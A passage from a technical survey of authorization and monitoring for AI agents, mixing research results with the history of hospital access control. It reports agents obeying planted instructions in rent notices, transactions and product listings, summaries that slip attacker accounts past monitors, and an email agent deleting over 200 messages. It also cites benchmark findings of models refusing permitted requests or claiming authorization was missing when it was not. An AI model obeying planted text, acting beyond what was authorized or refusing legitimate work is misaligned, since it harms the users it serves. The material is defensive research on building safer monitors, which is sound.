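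Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the work, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. The classifier checks again when the subagent finishes, because an injection might have misled the subagent. This second check covers everything the subagent did, but the actions have already run by then, and if the check finds a problem it only adds a warning to the results. Newer versions of Claude Code also check each message an agent sends to another before delivering it.

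### Memory that adds permissions

Agents that work for days or weeks keep notes on what people have told them, including what the agents may and may not do. Errors in these notes can change the task even without an attacker. This appears to have happened with the safety researcher's inbox that Yan describes. In February 2026, an email agent's software condensed the conversation and lost the owner's instruction to confirm first. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages.

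*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measures how often such notes go wrong. In one scenario, a manager lets an employee buy lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record grants nothing, but the model keeping the notes adds refreshments to the permission. An agent then reads the notes and places an order nobody authorized.

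The results depended mostly on how the model updated its notes. When it wrote structured notes once from the full history, agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests on average. When it revised the notes after each new batch of messages without rereading the old ones, they carried out 27.7%. In the worst case, the notes wrongly permitted 45.4% of unauthorized requests. Once a false permission was in the notes, agents acted on it 99.0% of the time.

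Rewriting the notes from the full history after every third batch reduced the average to 4.3%, but the improvement could be short-lived. In one small test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rewrite came last and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. Cerruti and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult cases, so real notes probably go wrong less often. But if an agent acts on a false permission in its records, a monitor that relied on the same records would have no reason to flag the action.

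A related loss occurred in Hu's experiments, where summaries dropped the warning that a claim was unverified. In both studies, a model caused the damage while trying to preserve what people had said.

### When a summary replaces the request

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that compaction can undo the protection of a derived policy.

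They tested Progent, which has a model write its policy from the user's message. When Claude Code and Codex compact a conversation, they insert the summary as a user message, so the latest user message isn't from the user. Codex does this only when it compacts on the user's own machine. The summary was the latest user message after all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. Eight other programs for running agents, including Gemini CLI and OpenHands, contain code that does the same.

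Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. One of the transactions contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker. The agent tries to obey, and Progent blocks the payment because answering a question about spending doesn't require one. The session is then compacted into a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent's model treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy from it. Progent then correctly enforces that policy, which permits exactly one payment, to the attacker.

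Of 100 attacks carried through compaction, 31 succeeded with Progent and 33 with no defense. 26 succeeded when the test was repeated with Progent. These runs used GPT-4o mini, a weak model, as both the agent and the summarizer.

The summary's effect depended on its position as well as its content. When the researchers put the summary in the user's place, 16 of 30 policies named the attacker's account. When they supplied the same text as a tool result, none of 28 did.

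Progent normally writes its initial policy once per session, so later summaries would not affect it. But a policy fixed at the first request blocks much of what the user asks for later, so Fei and colleagues tested Progent with a new policy for each request. In two-task sessions without attacks, agents completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions with this setup, compared with 7 of 60 under a fixed policy.

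In their most striking test, the policy writer had all the information it needed. The user states her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The table counts the policies that would allow a payment to the attacker's account.

| What the policy writer read | GPT-4o wrote the policy | GPT-5.5 wrote the policy |
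|---|---|---|
| Summary, after a notice with the account as plain data | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| Summary, after a notice with an injected instruction | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| The user's own words | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The summaries listed the notice's account next to the landlord's, and the policy writer often allowed payments to both. A permissive policy doesn't always lead to a theft, because the agent may still pay the right account. When GPT-5.4 mini worked from the summary under these policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

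Leaving out the summary doesn't solve the problem. "Pay this month's rent" contains no account number, so a policy written from that message alone let the agent pay anyone. The policy writer also needs the user's earlier messages. Fei and colleagues built a gate that carries those messages across compaction unchanged.

Summaries that omit the attacker's account can also lead to loose policies. In other banking tests, 410 summaries omitted the account, and none of the resulting policies named it. But 78 of those policies would still have allowed the payment, usually because they didn't restrict the recipient.

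The same weakness can affect monitors that judge each action. Meta's AlignmentCheck compares an action with the user message that opens the session record, and after compaction that message is the summary. Before compaction, AlignmentCheck flagged the attacker's payment in 38 of 40 cases. Afterwards, it allowed the payment in 42 of 180 cases where the summary kept the attacker's account and in 8 of 162 where the summary didn't.

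Codex's own monitor did better. When the researchers altered a stored summary to present the payment as the user's pending request, an older version of the monitor approved 5 of 33 payments. On October 15, 2026, OpenAI changed the monitor to treat summaries as the assistant's words, and the newer version approved none. With unaltered summaries, both versions approved 2 of 33 payments when the user had told the agent to follow the landlord's notice, and none of 18 when the user had not.

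Fei and colleagues also ran the rent test in live Claude Code sessions. When the notice gave the account as plain data, four of five policies written from the product's summaries would have let the agent redirect the rent. Progent's model wrote those policies, so the test doesn't show whether auto mode's classifier would have allowed the payment.

### A limit on monitors that read only text

Better summaries largely solve the problem of planted instructions. In one set of tests, newer models kept the attacker's account or address in 220 summaries and marked it as suspicious in 219 of them. Across several models and prompts, policies named the attacker in 7 of 230 cases where the summary marked the account as suspicious and in 349 of 536 where it didn't. Adding one sentence of warning to otherwise identical summaries lowered the share of policies that named the attacker from 61% to 39%.

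Summaries rarely mark planted data. In a test where the user first asked what a document said and then told the agent to act on it, the summaries marked all 79 injected instructions they kept but none of the 80 accounts and addresses planted as data. The policies named the attacker in 9 cases with injected instructions and 55 with planted data.

Fei and colleagues prove that some of this difference is unavoidable. They consider any monitor whose input contains no evidence of who wrote what, apart from the text itself. Let p_L be the probability that the monitor honors a genuine record, for instance by allowing a payment to the account in a real landlord's notice. Let p_A be the probability that it honors a forged one. Then

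p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the monitor reads when the record is genuine and when it is forged. TV is the total variation distance between them:

TV(P_L, P_A) = ½ Σ |P_L(t) − P_A(t)|, summed over all possible texts t

The distance between genuine and forged texts is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The difference in how a monitor treats genuine and forged records can't exceed this distance.

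Suppose a monitor reads rent notices of four kinds. The first column of figures shows what share of genuine notices each kind makes up, and the other columns describe three possible attackers.

| Kind of notice | Genuine | Careless forger | Perfect forger | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, correct reference number | 70% | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| Usual layout, no reference number | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
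| Unfamiliar layout | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Orders addressed to the assistant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Distance from genuine notices | | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

For the careless forger, the differences are 20, 5, 15 and 0 percentage points, and half their sum is 20 points, or 0.2. A monitor that accepts only the first kind of notice honors 70% of genuine notices and 50% of forgeries, a gap of 20 points, which is the largest possible. If it also accepts the second kind, it honors 90% of genuine notices but 75% of forgeries.

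If forged notices are indistinguishable from genuine ones, a monitor that accepts 90% of genuine notices will also accept 90% of forgeries, however capable its model is. A monitor can in principle catch every injected instruction without rejecting any genuine notices, because no real landlord's notice contains orders for an AI assistant.

Forged data is therefore harder to catch than a forged instruction. A genuine notice would also contain an account number, and the attacker can copy the format. An injected instruction has to steer the agent, and text that does so usually doesn't look like an ordinary document. The difference is smaller for tasks like the to-do list, where the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds.

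Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a similar argument without a formal proof. Their example is an email asking for a travel refund that the department head has supposedly approved. A monitor will block real approvals if it rejects such claims and allow invented ones if it accepts them.

They also wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to act, and the other did not. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is chance. Meta had trained the detectors for a different task, recognizing injected commands. They also couldn't see what the user had asked for, which determined whether the claim was true.

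Fixed rules can't avoid the limit if they rely on the same text. A rule that refuses every new account refuses genuine notices along with forged ones.

The limit does not excuse the failures in the rent test, because the user had named the landlord's account herself. Before compaction, the harness had a record of which words were hers and which came from the notice, and with that record the policy writer never allowed the attacker's account. The summary put both accounts into a single user message, which removed the record of who had supplied each one.

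## Stated purpose in access control

Long before AI agents existed, organizations had to decide how far to trust a stated purpose. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets hospital staff use a patient's record for treatment or billing but not for gossip, so opening the same record can be legal or illegal depending on the reason. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed several ways for software to account for the reason, and hospital logs show how people respond when asked for one.

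### One referral under four kinds of control

Suppose a hospital physician, Dr. Osei, also owns a private practice with a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. He X-rays a patient called Nora and sends her record to his practice. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral is part of her treatment, but if it already showed what was wrong, she doesn't need the referral and he probably sent the record for the fee. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) gives this example without the names.

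Under role-based access control, Dr. Osei's permissions depend only on his job. As Sandhu (1997) explains in *Role-Based Access Control*, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, and people get those permissions by becoming members of a role. If physicians may send records to outside specialists, the system allows Dr. Osei's referral whether or not Nora needs it.

Attribute-based control adds conditions about the person, the data or the situation. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) adds such conditions to roles. In one example, members of a marketing team may use customer data for service updates only if they are assigned to send them and it is between 9 am and 5 pm. A hospital could similarly let physicians send records only for patients on their own ward and only during their shift. This rule would stop Dr. Osei from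 sending the records of patients on other wards, but he could still send Nora's during his shift because she is on his ward.

Neither control considers what work is under way. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, objected that permissions therefore open too early, stay open after the work is finished, and allow any number of uses. Their alternative imitates a signature on a paper form, which allows certain actions for a limited time. Ordinary access control defines permissions by three things, and task-based control adds two more:

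ordinary: P ⊆ S × O × A

task-based: P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

P is the set of permissions, S the people, O the objects and A the actions. U limits how often and how long someone can use a permission, and AS is the set of authorization-steps, the electronic counterparts of signatures. A step is dormant until a task invokes it. If the request succeeds, the step becomes valid and its permissions take effect. Each use of a permission lowers its count of remaining uses, and the permission expires when the count reaches zero.

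For Nora's referral, the hospital could require a completed X-ray and a second physician's signature. Dr. Osei could then send her record once. If he tried again a month later, the system would block him. It would still check only whether a colleague had signed for the referral, not whether she needed it.

Sapien's policy for the refund works in much the same way, since it fixes the order of the calls and allows only one payment. But a hospital can design its referral procedure once and use it for thousands of patients, while a general-purpose agent's steps depend on what the user types.

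Byun and colleagues made the purpose itself part of the check. Each request names a purpose, and each piece of data carries a label that lists allowed and forbidden purposes. The purposes form a tree, with general ones such as marketing above specific ones such as special offers by email. The system first checks whether the person's role may use data for the stated purpose. It then compares the purpose with the label and grants the request when

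a ∈ D(allowed) and a ∉ D(forbidden) ∪ U(forbidden)

Here a is the stated purpose. D(X) contains the purposes in X and everything below them in the tree, and U(X) contains everything above them. If Nora's label allows treatment and forbids marketing, a request for diagnosis passes because diagnosis is a kind of treatment. A request for "any purpose" fails because it would include marketing.

Dr. Osei only has to enter "treatment" as his purpose. Physicians may use records for treatment, and Nora's label allows it, so the system sends the record. It has checked that he may claim this purpose, but it has no evidence that the claim is true.

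The table shows how the four controls would handle different requests.

| Request | Right verdict | Role | Attributes | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Osei sends the record after an unclear X-ray | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| He sends it after a clear X-ray, for the fee | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow, if a colleague signed | Allow, if he enters "treatment" |
| He sends it again after Nora has gone home, for another fee | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, if he enters "treatment" |
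| A physician from another ward sends it in an emergency | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse until someone signs | Allow |

None of them reliably stops the unnecessary referral. The attribute and task controls prevent the repeat, but they also block the emergency.

Later designs rely less on the purpose the user enters. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) uses attributes of the person and the context to verify the purpose. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows* (Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard) links purposes to established sequences of work. Immuta's *Limit to Purpose Policies* describes a commercial product that attaches purposes to projects. If a data governor limits a dataset to research, people can use it only while working in a project that has research among its purposes. This prevents users from choosing a new purpose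 for every request, but someone in a research project can still look up a neighbor.

### Purpose depends on a plan

The systems described so far assume that someone already knows which actions serve which purpose. Tschantz and colleagues tried to define this relationship, proposing that an action is for a purpose if and only if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

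They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices with uncertain results. It consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for taking each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. The reward represents how well an action serves one particular purpose. The value of taking action a in state s is

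Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ t(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over all possible next states s′

Here r is the immediate reward, t is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the most someone can expect to gain from that state. A person who cares only about the purpose chooses the action with the highest value.

In the hospital example, the purpose is treatment, and a diagnosis earns a reward of 12. An X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise, the physician has to send the record to his practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. With γ set at 0.9 for illustration, the values are:

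| X-ray | Diagnose at once | Send the record first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | Not possible | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |

A physician who wanted only to treat Nora would send her record if the X-ray was unclear and diagnose her at once if it was clear. The recipient and contents would be the same in both cases, so whether sending the record is for treatment depends on what the physician had already learned from the X-ray.

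An action can be for a purpose without being necessary for it. If Dr. Osei could either send the record or order an MRI scan, neither would be necessary, but whichever he chose would still be for diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues instead ask whether the rest of the plan would have worked equally well without the action. If so, the action is redundant and doesn't count as being for the purpose. An action can also be for a purpose even if it fails to achieve it, as the test at the practice does 20% of the time.

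Tschantz and colleagues compared this definition with ordinary usage by surveying people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analyzing 187 responses. Participants read about a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record with a specialist under a policy that permitted sharing only for treatment. When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% thought the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the case worker had planned to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% thought the case worker had broken the policy and 24% disagreed.

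Most participants therefore judged by the plan rather than the result. But the descriptions stated the plan outright, which may have led participants to give it more weight. Auditors and monitors usually have to infer the plan.

The redundancy test is stricter than the relevance test in Task Shield, which allows any action that contributes to the user's task. The redundancy test would catch an agent that deleted ten branches when deleting two would have worked equally well, but not the agent that searched for other access tokens after its own credentials failed, because that agent couldn't finish the task without another token.

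### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor has a log of actions and no direct view of the plan behind them. Let L be the set of histories that could have produced the log, and B(p) the set of histories possible for someone planning only for purpose p. If the policy permits an action only for treatment, the auditor can prove a violation when

L ∩ B(treatment) = ∅

Suppose the log contains an X-ray, a clear result, a referral and then a diagnosis. A doctor planning only for treatment would not have made the referral, so the auditor concludes that Dr. Osei broke the policy. This conclusion depends on the auditor's model, in which second opinions never improve a diagnosis. If they sometimes do, the referral might have been part of the treatment.

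Now suppose the X-ray was unclear. A physician would have sent the record whether the purpose was to treat Nora or to collect the fee. In an earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz and colleagues concluded that the auditor "can never be sure of the purposes behind an action."

Some policies instead forbid a purpose, as when Yahoo promised not to use the contents of people's email for marketing. The same comparison can prove that someone complied with such a policy.

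| Policy | Log fits no plan for the purpose | Log fits a plan for the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violation | Undecided |
| Not for profit | Compliance | Undecided |

An auditor with limited time can focus on logs that fit a plan for profit but not one for treatment. Tschantz and colleagues think it is practically impossible to prove that someone acted only for an allowed purpose, but they don't think this matters much, because someone whose actions all fit the allowed purpose is at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons. For example, if Nora needed the referral, she got it regardless of Dr. Osei's motive.

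The same is often true of agents. If a user's task requires a payment, it rarely matters why the agent proposed it. The motive matters more when the actions are part of something larger, as when attackers split a job into steps that look harmless on their own.

The model also assumes that people plan well and pursue one purpose at a time. Dr. Osei may want both to treat Nora and to earn the fee, and Tschantz and colleagues found it hard to say which purpose an action serves when someone has several. Agents also plan poorly. An agent that opens the wrong file first has taken a redundant step, but it was still trying to do the user's task. A monitor that applied the definition strictly would block many such steps.

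### Judging each call as it comes

Tschantz and colleagues chose to study audits because hindsight often provides the perspective needed to judge a purpose. An action monitor has to decide before the action runs, without seeing what the agent does next. It can block an action that no good plan for the task would include at that point, but an action that fits a good plan could still serve another purpose.

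Even this limited check requires some history. If Dr. Osei sent the record before taking the X-ray, the referral couldn't have been for treatment, because his practice analyzes only X-rays. A monitor would need the order of events to detect this. It would also need the result of an earlier action to distinguish a clear X-ray from an unclear one. For an agent's monitor, that means reading tool outputs, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier because they can contain planted text.

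The calculation is also slow. Tschantz and colleagues tested their auditing program on 33 small models of a regional service that shares patients' records. With 1,088 states, one check took 1.3 to 27 seconds on a small laptop of the time. With 16,250 states, it took about 4 to 70 minutes. Today's computers are much faster, but the number of states grows very quickly as a model becomes more realistic.

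They suggested running the analysis in advance and turning the results into simple instructions. In their example, a physician could either read the record of someone who might become a patient or study general medical literature. When the chance of seeing that person was 1 in 10,000, reading the record was justified only if it improved their treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. The service could therefore forbid physicians to read a record unless they had reason to think the patient was much more likely than average to need them. This rule is derived from a purpose, but it is fixed, so a monitor can apply it without working out anyone's plan, as long as it has evidence that the patient is likely to come.

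### Breaking the glass

Many hospitals have an emergency override, known as "break the glass", so that strict access rules don't keep a physician from an unconscious patient's record. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a clinician who overrides the normal controls must give a reason, the system logs the access, and someone reviews it later. If Nora collapsed at night, a physician from another ward could enter "emergency treatment" and open her record immediately.

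The value of a stated reason depends on the later review, so the software doesn't have to assess it. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (2013), Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues describe systems that alert a responsible person by email, text message or phone so that someone can investigate. Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* is stricter. Staff who grant themselves access must document why, and the organization must follow up every case as a departure from normal procedure.

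That works only if overrides are rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system that made extensive use of overrides and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021) gives rounded figures from a study in Norway. Staff had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so.

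Spending just five minutes following up each of those 50,000 records would take more than 4,000 hours. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the log they studied could not feasibly be audited for misuse. The log was huge, and many of the reasons recorded in it were either standard options chosen from a list or too uninformative to help.

Those results don't show how often staff abused the system. Most of the accesses may have been for ordinary care that the normal permissions didn't cover. In that case, staff learned to use the override routinely, and a dishonest access looked like all the others. An action monitor with too many false blocks creates the same problem.

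Some staff did give informative reasons, which Rostad and Edsberg found useful for identifying needs that the hospital could meet with better permissions, so that staff wouldn't have to use the override. A developer could use the explanations for agents' blocked actions in the same way. Even if an explanation is poor evidence that one action was authorized, hundreds of similar explanations may show that a rule is too strict.

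### Looking for the reason elsewhere

An auditor can check other hospital records instead of relying on what the physician typed. If Nora had an appointment with Dr. Osei on Tuesday, the hospital's schedule explains why he opened her record that day. In many databases, including medical ones, other stored information can explain most accesses. This approach, called explanation-based auditing, appeared in computer science research in 2011.

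The software uses general patterns, called explanation templates. One template might be:

```
explained(access) when an appointment exists with
    appointment.patient == access.patient
 && appointment.doctor  == access.user
```

An administrator can write the templates, or an algorithm can find them by searching for relationships that connect many users to the patients whose records they open. The auditor then examines only the accesses that no template explains.

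According to Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a summary of the commercial version, the method filters out 95% to 99% of accesses and ranks the rest by how suspicious they look. Out of a million hospital accesses, auditors would still have 10,000 to 50,000 to consider, but could start with the most suspicious. These figures, which come from the developer's own pitch, measure how much work the tool saves, not how many improper accesses it finds or wrongly explains.

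The method can err in two ways. If a physician opens a record to give a colleague quick advice in a corridor, the advice may go unrecorded, and an honest access then looks suspicious. The commercial version tries to fill in such missing facts. The method can also find an explanation for an access that was improper. Dr. Osei's appointment with Nora explains why he opened her record, even if he then made an unnecessary referral. The appointment is evidence that he was treating her, but not that everything he did with her record was part of the treatment.

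Still, an appointment is usually better evidence than a typed reason. A curious employee can easily type "treatment", but would have to alter the schedule or involve a colleague to create an appointment. This advantage disappears if the employee can freely add appointments. The equivalent for a refund agent would be a record of the original sale, which supports the refund only if neither the agent nor the person asking for the money could have created it.

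### What hospitals can rely on afterwards

Tschantz and colleagues note that some hospitals avoid delays in emergencies by letting physicians open any record, then check for abuse later. This can work partly because a hospital knows who its physicians are, so it can train those who misunderstand the rules and discipline or dismiss those who break them. The prospect of an audit may also deter abuse, although an audit can't make a disclosed record private again.

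An agent has no job or license to lose. Its developer can retrain it after a mistake, but that is closer to repair than deterrence. If a web page misled the agent, the log records the agent and its user, but the attacker may be impossible to find. If someone stole a session, the log records the victim's name. Later review is a stronger safeguard against an employee who misuses an agent under their own name, because the employer can hold that person responsible.

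Agents are easier to check than physicians in some ways. Their harness can record every tool call and the request that prompted it, whereas nobody writes down most of what a physician is trying to do. Most agent tasks can also wait while the monitor spends several seconds looking for supporting evidence, or while a person provides it. A monitor can therefore refuse more often than a hospital could, as long as it doesn't interrupt people so often that they switch it off.

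Typed reasons are also likely to fail differently for agents than for hospital staff. Busy staff wrote too little for an auditor to use, but a language model can easily produce a detailed justification for every call, including calls it made because of text that someone else planted. An agent's log would probably contain far fewer uninformative reasons than the hospital's, but the extra detail wouldn't make the reasons more likely to be true.

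## Context the monitor can verify

A monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent's reasons if it has a record that neither the agent nor an attacker can write. When Alex asks an agent to issue a refund, the surrounding software can keep her exact words, note which account sent them and look up whether she may issue refunds. The monitor can still compare each action with the task, but it counts text as part of the task only if the record shows who wrote it. Security researchers call a record of who wrote a text its provenance.

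Several mechanisms provide such records, and each leaves something unverified.

| Mechanism | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Who wrote a document | Whether the document is true |
| Capability list | What this user may do | Whether the current task calls for it |
| Authentication code | That these exact words arrived as the user's message | Whether the user is honest |
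| Signed purchase mandate | That the user approved a cart or a set of limits | Whether the purchase is what she wanted |
| Fresh confirmation | That someone with the user's key approved this action | Whether that person understood it |
| Identity check | Who holds the account | What that person intends to do |
| Server-checked explanation | Whether the agent's stated reason matches the records | Whether the recorded request is honest |

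### Source labels and capability lists

A source label shows the model who wrote a document and whether the software verified the author. A capability list sets out what the current user may do. Many agents receive neither. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, examined four related open-source programs, including OpenClaw, that connect agents to chat apps and tools. Once any of these programs accepts a message, the model can't distinguish the user's request from one in a document it reads. None of the programs shows the model what the user may do.

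SudoBench, published in November 2026, tests whether models use this information well. It has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list if the label shows that a verified colleague wrote the memo, but not if the author is an outsider whose identity the software couldn't verify. The user's request and the memo are identical in both scenarios.

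In a second group of pairs, the user asks for the action directly, and the two cases differ only in whether she has permission. In a third group, the request appears in a verified colleague's document, and again only the permissions differ. A model passes a pair only if it acts when authorized and refrains when not, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The table gives the average results for ten models from early 2026.

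| Context the model received | Both halves right | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Both halves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Capability list | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

The 5.8% is due to chance, because without the extra context the model receives the same text in both halves. When given both labels and lists, models carried out 14% of unauthorized requests instead of 60%. But they failed to complete 37% to 39% of authorized requests whatever context they received.

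Siu and colleagues then calculated the effect of adding a perfect monitor that blocked every unauthorized call. The share of pairs with both halves right rose only to 63%. In the remaining pairs, the model never made the call it was supposed to make, which a monitor that only blocks calls cannot fix.

In an audit of 500 such failures, 22% were refusals because the material seemed sensitive (for instance, "HR data"), even though the user had permission. In another 12%, the model claimed that some authorization was missing when the software hadn't indicated this. Other failures weren't refusals. Some followed file reads that the test software didn't support, and with both kinds of context, 15% occurred because the agent reached the test's limit of five turns. Excluding the failures at the turn limit raises the completion rate for authorized requests from 63% to 67%.

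The models behind this average differed widely. With full context, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98% to 100% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. A monitor would therefore help Grok much more than GPT-5.4.

A label is useful only if the model follows the software's version and ignores imitations. When Siu and colleagues put false labels or permissions inside documents, models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted nine of 15 false permissions. These forgeries were simple, and attackers who adapted theirs to a model might succeed more often.

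Code can enforce a capability list by looking up each call, without relying on the model's judgment. Source labels are harder to enforce because the monitor has to identify which document led to the call. Systems such as CaMeL come close to doing this by tracking where each value came from.

Labels and lists together still don't fully define the task. Suppose the firm's head of strategy, who may share client contacts, asks the agent only to summarize a colleague's memo, and the memo includes a request to send someone the contact list. The colleague is verified and the head of strategy has permission, but she didn't ask the agent to send anything. SudoBench assumes that verified colleagues may give the agent tasks. An organization that lets only the user do so would need different answers for some pairs.

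### Authenticating the user's messages

A source label doesn't help if the software attaches it to the wrong text, as happens when a model-written summary replaces the user's message after compaction. Fei and colleagues address this with a "witnessed-request gate". The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the agent's policy receives only the user's own messages.

The gate relies on message authentication codes. Such a code is a short tag computed from a text and a secret key, and without the key nobody can produce the right tag for a different text. The gate works in four steps:

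1. When a message arrives from the user, the harness numbers it and computes a tag from the text, the number, the source and the session.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies every tagged message word for word. It then computes another tag for the whole list, in order.
3. Before a model writes a new policy, the gate checks all the tags and confirms that the list contains every message the harness has tagged so far.
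4. If all the checks succeed, the policy writer receives the messages. If any check fails, the gate installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

Suppose a user writes "Pay Raj $400" and later "Don't pay Raj after all." The tags on the messages stop an attacker from inserting a request. The tag on the list stops the attacker from repeating the first message after the second, and the completeness check stops the attacker from removing the cancellation. Fei and colleagues prove that, if the keys stay secret and the harness attributes messages correctly, an attacker can make the gate refuse everything but can't influence the policy.

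They tested the gate with Progent in 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions.

| Policy written from | What the agent read | Policies that would permit the attack | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
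| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read a summary. One succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also succeeded without compaction, so the gate didn't cause it. The gate's policies still permitted some attacks because the user's request didn't specify the recipient. With only 40 sessions, a true success rate of a few percent could have produced no successes.

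The gate also worked in the rent test, where the user had named her landlord's account and a forged notice listed a different one. GPT-5.4 mini tried 34 times to pay the account in the notice, and the gate's policy blocked every attempt.

A simpler filter may be enough in some products. OpenAI's Codex keeps the user's messages separate from summaries when its monitor reviews an action. Fei and colleagues built a similar filter, which gave the policy writer the same text as the gate in all 40 sessions. But when the conversation passed through a file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted old messages that an attacker had replayed, while the gate rejected them. Across 608 trials of eight kinds of attack, the gate never passed on an attacker's text or an incomplete list. Its checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

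The gate can't stop an attack that uses a forged document the user has chosen to rely on. Suppose the user writes "Pay this month's rent to the account in the landlord's notice", but an attacker wrote the notice. The gate correctly delivers her words, but the account number comes from the notice. The limit on monitors that read only text applies here too, so the harness would need evidence of who sent the notice, such as the landlord's digital signature.

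Two other gaps follow from what counts as the user's message. If she pastes the forged notice into her message, the gate treats the whole text as hers. If a thief uses her stolen session, the harness tags his messages as hers and the gate preserves them unchanged.

### Signed purchases

In shopping, a signature can cover the terms of the purchase itself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which specifies a system Google introduced for agent payments, defines two signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular cart, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

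Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most $120 but won't be online when the agent finds a pair. The purchase then works like this:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates containing her limits, and she approves them.
2. The agent finds a pair for $110, and the merchant signs the cart.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its own key, which the open mandates name.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures, confirm that the mandates refer to the same cart, and test it against her limits.

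Code must do the checking, even if a merchant uses a language model for other things. An open mandate is therefore much like a derived policy that the user has signed. A model may have drafted the limits, but the user has had a chance to correct them, and neither the agent nor a merchant can loosen them afterwards.

According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), a mandate's signature, key and expiry time are supposed to guarantee that it is authentic, unaltered and current. They don't guarantee that the agent chose the right product. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this by asking a shopping agent built on AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for outdoor basketball shoes, with instructions planted in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what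 the user wanted. Without the planted text, it never put an irrelevant product first.

The mandates stayed valid because the manipulation happened before anyone signed. The test used only one shopping request and measured rankings rather than completed purchases. A user would still have had to approve the cart.

In a second test, Debi and colleagues had a dishonest user try to obtain other customers' data. The agent disclosed it in two of ten trials. In one case, the agent accepted the user's claim to be someone else. Signing the purchase doesn't protect that data if a model relies on an unverified claim to decide whose data to retrieve.

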